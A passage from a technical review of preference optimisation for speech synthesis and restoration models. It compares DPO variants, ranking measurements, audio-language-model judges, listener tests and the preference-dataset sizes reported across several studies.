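Tian and colleagues, in contrast, got their best results at β = 0.01. Their learning rate was less than a third of Vu and colleagues', and they made about 350 updates on large batches, whereas Vu and colleagues made around 36,000 on very small ones. The two speech models also produce very different numbers of codes per second. A developer therefore can't copy a value of β from one system to another and expect the same effect. It's also unclear where between 0.01 and 0.1 DPO becomes unstable, because only two values were tested, on one student and one expert.

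The severe damage at β = 0.01 resembles the collapse that Li and colleagues saw with recordings at the same learning rate. They did not state their β, so a small value is one possible cause of the collapse.

### Likelihood is a poor guide to the result

At β = 0.1, whether the expert's speech became more or less probable did not determine whether a student improved. In both cases, some students improved and others got worse.

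| Student, expert and loss | Change for expert speech, per token | LibriTTS WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings, DPO | −0.348 | 3.87 → 4.59 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen speech, DPO | −0.318 | 3.87 → 3.27 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen speech, APO-zero | +0.152 | 3.87 → 3.32 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings, APO-zero | +0.138 | 9.50 → 11.78 |

In the first two rows, DPO lowered the likelihood of the expert speech by nearly the same amount with both experts. It also lowered the likelihood of the student's old speech by similar amounts (1.448 per token with recordings and 1.400 with Qwen speech). By these measures, the two models moved about equally far, but the one trained with recordings got worse and the one trained with Qwen speech got better. This suggests that at β = 0.1 recordings moved CosyVoice in an unhelpful direction, rather than merely too far. However, average likelihoods are a crude measure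 of distance, and the two experts' utterances are different sequences.

The second row also shows that a model can learn from a synthesiser through DPO without learning to reproduce its speech. CosyVoice became less likely to produce Qwen's exact tokens, but its own speech became more intelligible. CosyVoice can widen the margin between preferred and rejected responses by avoiding its own typical errors, and the probability it takes from the training utterances can go to new utterances with fewer of those errors.

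Likelihoods still help diagnose what a loss function has done. In the experiments with CosyVoice and recordings, WER rose as the likelihood of the chosen speech fell. With Qwen speech, the likelihood also fell but WER did not rise, so a developer has to test the generated speech as well.

### Starting with half-borrowed utterances

If expert speech is too unlike the student's, a gentler introduction might help. Vu and colleagues adapted the borrowed openings of InCo-DPO into a two-stage procedure called Bridge:

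1. Encode the expert's utterance in the student's tokens and keep the opening. For CosyVoice, this was the first 60% of the tokens of a recording or the first 80% of a Qwen utterance.
2. Have the student continue from there to the end of the text.
3. Use this mixed utterance as the chosen response and an utterance made entirely by the student as the rejected one. Train for one pass.
4. Have the partly trained student generate new rejected utterances.
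5. Pair them with the expert's complete utterances and train for a second pass, with the original student still serving as the reference model.

For a recording of 250 tokens, the first chosen response would consist of 150 tokens from the recording followed by 100 from CosyVoice. Unlike in InCo-DPO, only the chosen response begins with tokens from the recording, so the student can still lower the loss by learning to recognise the expert's output.

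The next table compares Bridge with the direct approach, which uses complete expert utterances from the start. It gives CosyVoice's WER (%) on LibriTTS, where the untrained model had 3.87%.

| Loss | Recordings: direct, Bridge | Qwen speech: direct, Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59, 4.26 | 3.27, 4.27 |
| WPO | 4.81, 4.18 | 3.22, 4.29 |
| APO-zero | 3.73, 3.80 | 3.32, 3.38 |
| NCA | 3.76, 3.78 | 3.62, 3.48 |

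With recordings, Bridge reduced the damage from DPO and WPO but didn't make the model better than it was before training. With Qwen speech, where direct training worked well, Bridge eliminated the gains from both losses. It made little difference to APO-zero and NCA.

For GPT-SoVITS with recordings, the LibriTTS figures for Bridge look wrong. They would mean that Bridge undid the damage completely, because after DPO, APO-zero and NCA the WER, speaker similarity and predicted quality are all identical to the untrained model's, down to the last digit. After WPO, only the WER differs, by 0.01 points. The same models' likelihoods and SEED results did change, so it is hard to see how all three LibriTTS measurements could have stayed the same. These rows are too doubtful to support any conclusion about Bridge. With Qwen speech, Bridge lowered GPT-SoVITS's LibriTTS WER for three of the four losses,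 by at most 0.53 points, and had mixed effects on SEED.

### Where the gains disappeared

To find out when CosyVoice lost its gains from Qwen speech, Vu and colleagues tested the model on the same 1,000 utterances after each pass. On these utterances, the untrained model had a WER of 3.91% and Qwen3-TTS had 3.08%.

| Loss | Bridge, after first pass (%) | Bridge, after second pass (%) | Direct (%) |
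|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.19 | 4.23 | 3.30 |
| WPO | 3.31 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| APO-zero | 3.39 | 3.38 | 3.31 |
| NCA | 3.48 | 3.49 | 3.65 |

The first pass worked with every loss, and for DPO it did at least as well as two passes of direct training. The second pass raised the WER by 1.04 points for DPO (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.50) and by 1.01 points for WPO (0.68 to 1.39). These are among the few results with confidence intervals, which account for the choice of test speakers but not for chance differences between training runs.

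The small quality gap between the student and the expert may explain this. After the first pass with DPO, the student's WER was 3.19%, almost as low as the expert's 3.08%. If the training texts were similar, many of the rejected utterances in the second pass were about as accurate as the chosen ones. The utterances in each pair then differed mainly in their source, as they did with re-encoded recordings. Zhang and colleagues suggested a similar reason for SpeechAlign's decline in its fourth round.

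DPO also starts the second pass by pushing strongly against the student's newly improved speech. The first pass lowered the log-probability of the complete Qwen utterances by 0.16 per token. The partly trained student generated the new rejected utterances, so on average it gives them a higher probability than the original model does. With 250 tokens and β = 0.1, the average margin is therefore about −4 or lower, and a pair with a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.98. If the partly trained student were the new reference model, every pair would start with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5.

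Vu and colleagues similarly suggest that rejecting the improved student's speech may discourage what it learned in the first pass. They haven't isolated the cause, because the second pass changed the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the optimiser's state at once. They could test the explanation by keeping the original rejected utterances for the second pass, or by dropping pairs in which the student's new utterance is as good as the expert's.

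Moving too far from the original model can't explain the loss by itself, because direct DPO training moved the model further than the two Bridge passes did and still gave a lower WER. On the fixed sets of expert and student speech, direct training produced KL divergences from the original model of 0.39 and 0.64 per token, compared with 0.27 and 0.45 for the two Bridge passes combined.

### Is an expert needed at all?

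In these experiments, Qwen speech did better than recordings, but it wasn't compared with the student's own best samples. That comparison matters because a good sample from the student needs no re-encoding. *CosyVoice* reports that generating five versions of each test utterance and keeping the one a speech recogniser transcribed most accurately lowered the WER from 2.89% to 1.51%. Selecting samples with a recogniser makes this figure overstate the improvement, and the test sentences weren't exactly the same as those used with Qwen3-TTS. Even so, the best of a student's samples may be at least as intelligible as the expert's speech. Li and colleagues cut the error rate of a CosyVoice 2 model by a quarter using pairs of its own best and worst samples.

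An expert should have a clearer advantage when the student's samples all share the same mistake, such as a mispronounced name. Testing this would require separate results for words that the student almost never gets right.

Developers can also use a stronger synthesiser's speech for ordinary supervised training. *Bridging Data, Reasoning, and Alignment* (2026) describes generating 545,000 utterances with a version of Qwen3-TTS that designs voices from descriptions. A second model converted each utterance to the target speaker's voice. The developers then filtered out samples with unintelligible words, the wrong voice, poor sound quality or a style that didn't match the text.

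Vu and colleagues trained on expert speech without such a quality filter. They also didn't try SFT on the Qwen utterances, so we can't tell from their results how much the contrast with the student's speech adds to plain imitation. Imitation can hardly explain all of DPO's improvement, since DPO made the expert's utterances less probable. APO-zero and NCA made them more probable, so SFT might have achieved much of the same improvement as those two methods.

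All these results are for English, and the best expert may be different for other languages. In a comparison of 16 languages, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that its model had the lowest error rates in Japanese, Korean, Russian, Arabic, Malay and Thai, ahead of Qwen3-TTS and several commercial systems. Before any training, a developer could check a candidate expert by encoding its speech in the student's tokens, decoding those tokens back into sound and comparing the error rate with the student's.

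## Which measurements should rank speech, and do listeners agree with them?

A developer who builds pairs from a speech model's own samples has to rank those samples. Listening to ten samples of ten seconds each for every one of 10,000 sentences would take about 280 hours, so most developers rank them with an automatic measurement. DPO then trains the model towards whatever scores well on that measurement, even if listeners don't care about it.

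### What the measurements reward and miss

| Measurement | What improves the score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| WER or CER | Words that a recogniser transcribes correctly | Intonation, rhythm, sound quality |
| Speaker similarity (SIM) | A voice close to the one in the reference clip | Wrong words, unsuitable intonation |
| Predicted quality (UTMOS, NISQA, DNSMOS) | Speech that resembles highly rated recordings | Wrong words, the wrong voice |
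| Pitch distance from a recording | The same melody as one human reading | Other good ways to read the sentence |
| Score from an audio-language model | Whatever the instructions ask for, if the model detects it | Faults it can't detect |

Human speech doesn't always get the best scores. After DPO, Tian and colleagues' model had a higher average SIM and UTMOS than recordings of the real speakers. *MPO* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a Mandarin CER of 7.2% for human recordings and only 4.7% for its speech model before preference training. A model can therefore score better than human recordings on these measurements without sounding more natural.

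Predicted quality also becomes less useful as speech improves. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) compares quality predictors with listeners' choices on several collections of synthetic speech, from systems with obvious faults to leading commercial ones. The neural predictors agreed strongly with listeners on the faulty speech, but their agreement fell to chance on the cleanest speech. If a model already produces clean speech, ranking its samples by predicted quality may be close to random.

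In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), more than 1,900 people made over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages. Once the speech was free of noise and invented words, expressiveness and intelligibility influenced their choices most. WER measures intelligibility, but none of the usual measurements captures expressiveness directly.

### Ranking by one measurement or by several

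Tian and colleagues ranked the same kind of samples by SIM, WER and UTMOS in separate experiments. They then combined the three measurements by ranking each sample from 0 (best) to 9 on each one and adding the ranks.

| Ranked by | WER (%) | SIM | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 4.5 | 0.635 | 3.80 |
| SIM | 3.5 | 0.668 | 3.95 |
| WER | 3.6 | 0.653 | 3.95 |
| UTMOS | 3.3 | 0.649 | 4.25 |
| Sum of the three ranks | 3.1 | 0.663 | 4.20 |

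Every ranking improved all three averages. Ranking by SIM gave the best SIM and ranking by UTMOS gave the best UTMOS, but ranking by WER gave the worst WER of the four trained models. Tian and colleagues suggest that WER reflects local errors, whereas DPO acts on the whole utterance. Ties may also contribute. The WER of a 20-word sentence changes in steps of 5 percentage points, so several of its ten samples may tie at 0%, and WER cannot then rank them. Adding the SIM and UTMOS ranks breaks these ties.

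Xia and colleagues found more conflict between measurements. They generated ten samples for each text in a 100-hour Mandarin corpus and ranked them by CER, by SIM or by prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. They measured prosody as the difference in pitch between a sample and the human recording, after aligning the two in time.

| Ranked by | CER (%) | SIM | Pitch error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.72 | 0.548 | 0.337 |
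| CER | 4.24 | 0.549 | 0.322 |
| SIM | 5.50 | 0.576 | 0.283 |
| Pitch error | 4.86 | 0.537 | 0.237 |
| Sum of the three ranks | 4.30 | 0.564 | 0.218 |
| MPO | 3.90 | 0.577 | 0.279 |

Ranking by SIM made the speech less intelligible, and ranking by pitch error made the voice less similar. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, badly garbled samples may have scored poorly on every measurement, so any of the three could have been used to identify them. Measurements are more likely to disagree when all the samples are fairly good. Neither study reports how strongly its measurements were correlated, so this explanation is a guess.

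### Combining measurements that disagree

Suppose a model produces four versions of a 20-word sentence, with these invented scores. Ranks are in brackets, and 1 is the best.

| Utterance | WER (%) | SIM | UTMOS | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (1) | 0.70 (1) | 3.5 (4) | 6 |
| B | 5 (2) | 0.62 (3) | 4.0 (2) | 7 |
| C | 15 (4) | 0.66 (2) | 4.3 (1) | 7 |
| D | 10 (3) | 0.55 (4) | 3.7 (3) | 10 |

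A has every word right but the poorest predicted quality, while C sounds clean but gets three words wrong. Different rules turn the same four utterances into different pairs:

| Rule | Chosen over rejected |
|---|---|
| Best and worst WER | A over C |
| Best and worst SIM | A over D |
| Best and worst UTMOS | C over A |
| Best and worst sum of ranks | A over D |
| MPO's preference sets | A or C over D |
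| Better on all three measurements | B over D |

The pair of A and C gets opposite labels under WER and UTMOS. Summing the ranks avoids that contradiction but selects a pair in which the rejected utterance has a higher UTMOS than the chosen one.

Multidimensional preference optimisation (MPO), Xia and colleagues' method, collects the best utterance on each measurement into one set and the worst on each into another. The preferred set here is A and C, and the rejected set is C, D and A. An utterance can't stay in both sets, so MPO replaces it in one of them with the next utterance in the ranking. If MPO replaces A and C in the rejected set, D takes both their places. Training then draws one utterance at random from each set.

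C would be a poor example to learn from because it has three wrong words. Xia and colleagues rule out such examples by requiring every chosen utterance to have a CER of zero. They also require the chosen and rejected utterances to differ by at least 0.1 in both SIM and pitch error.

MPO gave a better CER and SIM than summing ranks, but a worse pitch error. Listeners preferred MPO's speech in 40.2% of comparisons and the summed-rank model's in 30.7%, with ties in the rest. Against the model before preference training, MPO won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 25.3%. Xia and colleagues attribute MPO's advantage over summed ranks to the preference sets, but they don't state whether the summed-rank pairs had to pass the same filters, so the filters alone might explain the difference.

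All these models also needed an SFT term to keep training stable. When Xia and colleagues left the term out while training on pairs ranked by CER, CER fell from 4.72% to 4.57% after 5,000 updates, then rose to 6.41% after 10,000 and 14.52% after 15,000. With the term, CER was 4.24% after nearly 20,000 updates.

*Beyond Labeled Datasets* (Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi) combines WER, SIM and UTMOS with a harmonic mean, which gives small numbers extra influence. The result therefore depends on how the ranks are numbered. If 1 is the best rank, a first place on any measurement helps a lot, and the harmonic mean picks A over D. If 4 is the best rank, a last place hurts a lot, and the harmonic mean picks B over D.

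### Requiring every measurement to agree

The strictest rule comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*. Speech restoration removes noise, echo and other damage from a recording. Their dataset, GenSR-Pref, has about 80,000 pairs in which the chosen output beats the rejected one on all four of these:

- NISQA, for perceived quality
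- DNSMOS, for distortion and background noise
- SpeechBERTScore, for whether the content still matches the clean original
- speaker similarity

This rule never labels an output as better if any measurement ranks it lower, but it discards many pairs. If the four measurements were independent, they would all agree on the order of two random outputs only one time in eight. They would agree more often if they were correlated.

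To test the rule, Zhang and colleagues trained a restoration model that generates tokens one at a time. (DNSMOS here means its overall score.)

| Pairs selected by | DNSMOS | NISQA | SpeechBERTScore | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.294 | 4.556 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| DNSMOS | 3.317 | 4.600 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| NISQA | 3.300 | 4.810 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
| SpeechBERTScore | 3.291 | 4.612 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
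| SIM | 3.285 | 4.577 | 0.792 | 0.901 |
| Agreement of all four | 3.331 | 4.850 | 0.803 | 0.904 |

Selecting pairs on which all four measurements agreed gave the best result on three of them and was only 0.001 behind the best on the fourth, although a ranking based on a single measurement might be expected to do better on that measurement. These pairs probably contain fewer measurement errors and wider quality gaps.

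The rule may work less well for text-to-speech, because a sentence has many good readings and the measurements may conflict more often. A damaged recording has only one correct restoration, the clean original, so getting closer to it should improve every score.

### Making laughter count

A measurement can also miss the very thing a developer wants to improve. Ordinary speech recognisers ignore laughs, coughs and sighs. The error rate that Li and colleagues used counts them, and a developer can make each one count for more than a syllable. With a weight of w for every non-verbal sound, the error rate is

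$$\frac{\text{cost of all errors}}{\text{number of syllables}+w\times\text{number of sounds}},$$

where an error costs w if it involves a sound and 1 otherwise.

For a text with nine syllables and one laugh, leaving out the laugh gives an error rate of 10% at a weight of w = 1 but 53% (10/19) at w = 10. Keeping the laugh but getting all nine syllables wrong gives only 47% (9/19) at w = 10. An utterance with a laugh and no correct syllables would then rank above a perfect reading without the laugh, though such extreme cases should be rare among a good model's samples.

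The weight affects which samples are labelled chosen or rejected but does not change the DPO loss. The table gives error rates (%) for sounds and then for words, on texts with one non-verbal sound and on texts with two or more.

| Weight w | One sound | Two or more sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.8, 2.74 | 39.3, 3.69 |
| 1 | 21.3, 2.09 | 28.4, 3.52 |
| 5 | 18.2, 2.60 | – |
| 10 | 18.1, 2.52 | 24.6, 3.91 |

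A higher weight improved the sounds but made the words less accurate. Li and colleagues found that word errors stayed below their starting level on texts with one sound, but a weight of 10 raised them above that level on texts with two or more.

When Li and colleagues ranked the samples with an ordinary recogniser instead, errors on sounds still fell from 32.8% to 25.8% on texts with one sound, but only from 39.3% to 37.7% on texts with two or more. They also ranked samples by error rate and UTMOS together, with one UTMOS point offsetting ten percentage points of error. This raised the model's UTMOS from 2.01 to 2.11 on texts with one sound and left the overall error rate almost unchanged.

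### Accurate speech that listeners disliked

*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest conflict between an error rate and listeners' judgements. The researchers wanted natural Korean speech for call centres, and started from a model trained on 36,000 hours of Korean and then on 18 hours of one call-centre worker's speech.

They first trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward combined the CER with a likelihood score, and a second version also included speaker similarity.

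They then tried three rounds of iterative DPO on human labels. In each round, people labelled 200 new pairs from the current model, which also served as the reference model.

Twenty-seven people cast 596 votes in blind comparisons of sentences from real calls. Shin and colleagues converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

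| Model | CER (%) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity | 42.63 | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

GRPO produced the most accurate speech but received the lowest listener rating, which implies that listeners would prefer the starting model about 91% of the time. Pitch varied less after GRPO, and Shin and colleagues describe the result as nearly monotone. When the reward included speaker similarity, the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence, which helps explain the CER of 42.63%.

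The evidence that DPO improved the model is much weaker. Only the second round beat the starting model, and its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each system took part in only about 130 comparisons, so this lead could easily be due to chance. The third round lowered the CER further, but its rating fell by 126 points.

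The comparison between GRPO and DPO doesn't isolate the effect of human labels either. GRPO trained on 1.6 million texts and DPO on 600 pairs, so GRPO had far more opportunity to change the model. A direct test would run DPO twice on the same candidates, once with human labels and once with pairs ranked by CER.

Human labels for speech need their own precautions. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares people's ratings of responses in text and of the same responses read aloud by a synthesiser. The audio ratings were as reliable as the text ratings and less biased towards length. But listeners have to hear the responses one after the other, and the order influenced their ratings. Agreement between the text and audio ratings was close to chance, so labels collected from text may not suit a spoken assistant.

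### Audio-language models as judges

An audio-language model accepts sound as well as text, so a developer can use it to judge qualities that error rates don't measure. Hu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus to label their 5,000 pairs. The model scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the candidates were ranked by a weighted sum of those scores. The weights were 30% for the correctness of the non-verbal sound, 25% for its effect on the listener, and 15% each for naturalness, sound quality and expression.

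A different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the finished models. SFT on the chosen utterances alone raised the test score from 73.96 to 75.00, while the full method raised it to 75.80. The comparisons between chosen and rejected utterances therefore account for less than half of the full method's gain.

Hu and colleagues also had native listeners rate the speech on the same five criteria, which allows a rough check of the judge. These are the ratings of the starting model:

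| Criterion | Chinese: Gemini, listeners | English: Gemini, listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Correct non-verbal sound | 4.52, 2.45 | 4.37, 2.89 |
| Effect of the sound | 4.41, 1.98 | 3.90, 2.68 |
| Expression | 4.22, 2.83 | 3.74, 3.05 |
| Naturalness | 3.73, 3.03 | 3.37, 3.33 |
| Sound quality | 3.02, 3.29 | 3.08, 3.42 |

Gemini gave its highest scores for the non-verbal sounds and its lowest for sound quality, while listeners did the reverse. One possible reason is that Gemini scored highly some laughs and sighs that listeners found unconvincing or didn't hear. The disagreement doesn't prove that the training labels were wrong, because those came from another model, Qwen, and depended only on differences between versions of the same text. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often Qwen and listeners picked the same version. After training, both Gemini and the listeners gave higher average ratings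 on every criterion, but the increases in the listeners' ratings were small compared with the uncertainty.

Li and colleagues found a sharper disagreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 listeners about whether DPO improved a model. Both compared the model after SFT alone with a version also trained with DPO on pairs ranked by error rate and UTMOS. Each of the 391 test utterances was heard by five of the listeners.

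| Criterion | Gemini's score: SFT, DPO | Listeners: prefer DPO, tie, prefer SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct non-verbal sounds | 3.35, 3.61 | 17.4, 68.6, 14.0 |
| Correct words | – | 9.5, 83.4, 7.1 |
| Overall naturalness | 2.37, 2.97 | 34.5, 30.6, 34.9 |

Listeners noticed slightly more accurate sounds and words after DPO, which matches the error rates. They found no significant difference in naturalness, although Gemini's naturalness score rose by 0.60 on a five-point scale. Gemini received all the systems' versions of a sentence together, which may have exaggerated small differences in its scores.

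Some of the judges' biases are predictable. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) compares five judge models with 15 listeners on utterances altered in controlled ways. All five judges preferred speech with richer content, whereas the listeners' choices were close to chance. This bias shouldn't affect text-to-speech pairs, because both utterances have the same words. However, three of the five judges also significantly preferred happy speech to neutral speech, while listeners were more divided. If one of these three judges ranked the samples, DPO could make a model sound cheerful regardless of the text.

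Developers can also train a judge model on human comparisons. *M5-TTS* (2026) describes VoiceJudge, a reward model trained on about 100,000 labelled speech pairs. As with judge models for text, its choice can depend on the order of the two responses. Swapping the order changed its choice in 7.4% of 311 test pairs.

Agreement with listeners is hard to interpret without knowing how well listeners agree with one another. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which presents another trained judge, therefore reports how often a single rater matches the majority. This figure overstates raters' consistency because each rater is counted as part of the majority. When two of three raters agree and the third doesn't, it is 66.7% by definition. If three people tossed coins to choose between two utterances, each would match the majority 75% of the time. *SpeechCritic* also reports a measure of agreement that corrects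 for chance.

### Training and testing on related measurements

Tian and colleagues used the same recogniser, speaker model and quality predictor to rank most of their pairs and to test the results. Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi also used their three measurements for both ranking and testing, and Zhang and colleagues tested restoration with the four measurements they had used to select pairs. Li and colleagues calculated their main error rates with the recogniser they had used to rank samples.

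Every measuring model has quirks, which DPO can pass on to the speech model. Suppose a quality predictor gives an extra 0.2 points to speech without audible breathing. Samples without breaths will then be chosen more often than their quality warrants, and DPO will train the model to leave out breaths between phrases. If the same predictor is used in the final test, this change will raise the model's score. Using more pairs doesn't remove the bias, just as it doesn't remove a labeller's bias towards long answers.

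Testing with a different measuring model from the one used for ranking reduces this risk. *AlignDPO* (2026), which tries to stop speech models from stalling or inventing words, ranks samples with a tool that matches each sound to its place in the text, then counts errors in the trained model's speech with a separate recogniser. Tian and colleagues also ran some tests with measuring models that were not used for ranking, and report that the improvements also appeared in those tests.

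Separate models can still share quirks, especially if they were trained on similar data. Hu and colleagues used one judge for ranking and another for testing, but gave both the same five criteria and weights. If the criteria omit something listeners care about, neither judge's scores will show the omission.

Listening tests offer a more independent check and often show smaller gains than automatic scores. Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi trained the speech model xTTSv2 with DPO on automatically ranked samples and compared it with a version fine-tuned on human recordings and transcripts. On VCTK, a multi-speaker corpus, the DPO model had a WER of 1.3% and a UTMOS of 4.11, against 4.1% and 3.69 for the fine-tuned version. On LJ Speech, a single-speaker corpus, its UTMOS was also higher, but its WER was slightly worse. In the listening test, the DPO model scored only 0.06 higher on naturalness and intelligibility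 combined. Listeners also found its voices slightly closer to the originals, although its SIM was lower on both corpora.

The size of the improvement in automatic scores didn't predict listeners' preferences in Zhang and colleagues' restoration experiments either. They trained three kinds of model: one that generates sound one token at a time, one that fills in masked tokens, and one that uses flow matching.

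| Model type | Gain in NISQA | Listeners: prefer DPO, tie, prefer original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 0.641 | 36.4, 42.4, 21.2 |
| Masked tokens | 0.519 | 45.5, 45.5, 9.1 |
| One token at a time | 0.388 | 54.5, 21.2, 24.2 |

The flow-matching model had the largest gain in predicted quality but the smallest lead among listeners. All the percentages are multiples of 1/33, so each row may be based on as few as 33 judgements, too few to rank the three models reliably. A listening test needs about 780 independent judgements, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference.

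## How many pairs are needed, and how varied must the texts and voices be?

Shin and colleagues trained their Korean speech model on 600 human-labelled pairs, whereas INTP, an automatically ranked speech dataset, has 251,511. Extra pairs help most when they contain something the existing pairs lack, such as a new kind of text, a new voice or a new mistake.

### Smaller selections of text pairs

Developers can reduce labelling work by choosing which responses to label. In UltraFeedback, four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated all 255,864 responses on four criteria, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) instead label only a few responses that are both good and different from one another. This produced better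 models than standard DPO for the same labelling budget.

A sophisticated selection rule can also do worse than a simple one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares rules for choosing which two responses to label, starting from a model that averaged 50.6 over four benchmarks. UltraFeedback's original pairs raised that average by 3.7 points, while pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling (DTS) raised it by only 2.3. DTS gained slightly more on AlpacaEval 2 but much less on mathematics and truthfulness. DTS picks two responses that could each be the best, so the quality gap in its pairs may often be small.

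Selecting pairs after labelling saves training time but not labelling work, and it can also produce a better model. Gao and colleagues got better results from the easiest half of UltraFeedback than from the whole dataset. Djuhera and colleagues' UltraMix, with about 190,000 pairs, also beat TuluDPO, which has 272,898, though most of its advantage came after they added pairs for particular skills.

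Selecting pairs takes computing time. Gao and colleagues needed three held-out losses for every pair, which takes about as much training as three passes over the full dataset. *Less is More* (2025) describes a way to score pairs that takes less computation. It trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, then uses that model's implicit rewards to sort the rest into pairs with strongly positive, near-zero and strongly negative margins. In one of its experiments, every selection rule picks 2,000 pairs for training, so the results show which rule picks better pairs. To find out whether a subset can replace the full dataset, a developer also has to train on the full dataset, and ideally on a random subset, because a single pass over fewer pairs changes the model less.

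### Training on one hour of speech

Tian and colleagues tested how little speech data DPO needs. Their full dataset drew its texts and voices from all 960 hours of LibriSpeech's training recordings. They cut this to 100, 10 and 1 hours but kept the number of training updates the same. All the resulting models, even the one trained on only 258 examples, came close to the performance of the model trained on the full set.

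With so few examples, training repeated each one many times. One pass over the full dataset took about 350 updates, so the same number of updates at the same batch size on one hour of data amounts to nearly a thousand passes. Li and colleagues' model, however, lost much of its ability to read aloud during a second pass over its own samples. The number of passes is therefore a poor predictor of when training will harm a model. The number of updates, the learning rate and β determine how much the model changes. Tian and colleagues also tried a batch size a tenth as large, which gave slightly lower speaker similarity and predicted quality.

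These results suggest that DPO mainly taught the model a general behaviour, such as avoiding the unlikely tokens that lead to garbled speech. A few hundred examples may be enough for that, but probably not for learning to pronounce hundreds of unfamiliar names. The main test also used audiobook sentences like those in training, so it provides little evidence about harder texts.

Adding data made a larger difference in Yao and colleagues' tests, where utterance-level DPO worked much better with 5,000 utterances than with 1,000. Some of that gain may have come from extra training, because the larger set also meant more updates unless the smaller one was repeated more often.

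### Difficult texts in INTP

In *Advancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Intelligibility across Diverse Domains via Preference Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the INTP preference dataset to improve speech models on texts they often misread. They tested three kinds of difficulty: tongue twisters and repeated words, code-switching (two languages in one sentence), and cross-lingual speech, where the reference voice speaks a different language from the text.

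The English and Chinese texts and reference clips came from Emilia-Large, a collection of real-world speech. The language model DeepSeek-V3 corrected the transcripts and helped turn them into four other versions. Tongue twisters appear only in the tests.

| Type of text | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A panda eats shoots and leaves. | 52,707 |
| Repeated | A panda panda eats shoots and leaves and leaves and leaves. | 55,346 |
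| Code-switching | 熊猫吃 shoots 和 leaves。 | 49,216 |
| Altered pronunciation | A pan duh eats shots n leafs. | 47,883 |
| Altered punctuation | A panda eats, shoots, and leaves. | 46,359 |

The last two versions are used to produce bad speech on purpose. A model reads the altered text aloud, and the resulting audio becomes the rejected response for the original sentence. The added commas change the pauses and turn "shoots" and "leaves" into verbs, an error that might not show up in a speech recogniser's transcript.

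Three speech models generated the utterances. ARS predicts speech tokens one at a time, MaskGCT fills in masked tokens, and F5-TTS uses flow matching. Each model produced five versions of an utterance using different settings. ARS sampled at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.2, while the other two were given target durations of 80% to 120% of the original recording's length.

Zhang and colleagues then paired utterances in two ways. Pairs within a model combine the model's lowest-WER version with its highest-WER version. Pairs across models combine one model's best version with another model's best or worst. In both kinds, the two WERs must differ by at least 6 percentage points. For example, if MaskGCT's best version has a WER of 0%, ARS's best has 12% and ARS's worst has 40%, then ARS's best version is chosen when paired with its worst but rejected when paired with MaskGCT's best. INTP has 123,161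 pairs within models and 128,350 across them.

The minimum difference removes many prompts. Each model attempted 12,000 regular prompts, which would give 36,000 pairs within models, but only 25,699 met the minimum. Kotoge and Sasaki lost far more, because their model usually gave an ambiguous word the same reading in every sample. The number of prompts a developer needs therefore depends on how often the model gets the same text right in some samples and wrong in others.

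Listeners checked the labels on 300 pairs in which both utterances came from the same model. They judged 73.0% of ARS's chosen utterances free of reading errors, compared with 45.7% of its rejected ones. For F5-TTS the figures were 88.1% and 15.8%, and for MaskGCT 90.9% and 47.1%. The labels usually favour the better utterance, but listeners noticed no reading error in nearly half of the rejected utterances from ARS and MaskGCT. In another 1,000 pairs, listeners found the chosen utterance more natural 72% of the time and the rejected one 13% of the time.

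### What INTP did for five models

Zhang and colleagues used INTP to train the three models that had supplied its speech and two that hadn't, CosyVoice 2 and their own model, Ints. For F5-TTS, they used flow-matching errors in place of log-probabilities, and for MaskGCT, they used the log-probabilities of the tokens it has to fill in. These quantities have very different scales, so they set β to 0.1 for ARS, 10 for MaskGCT and 1,000 for F5-TTS.

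The table gives WER (%) before and after training. In the last column, listeners judged what share of utterances had no reading errors.

| Model | Regular | Tongue twisters and repetition | Code-switching | Cross-lingual | Read correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 3.96 → 2.32 | 20.03 → 12.83 | 54.15 → 36.91 | 19.76 → 9.57 | 71.0 → 89.0 |
| F5-TTS | 3.44 → 2.38 | 16.84 → 12.97 | 33.99 → 15.98 | 16.86 → 7.13 | 69.2 → 84.8 |
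| MaskGCT | 2.34 → 2.23 | 12.43 → 9.13 | 29.06 → 19.70 | 12.34 → 7.87 | 87.1 → 93.5 |
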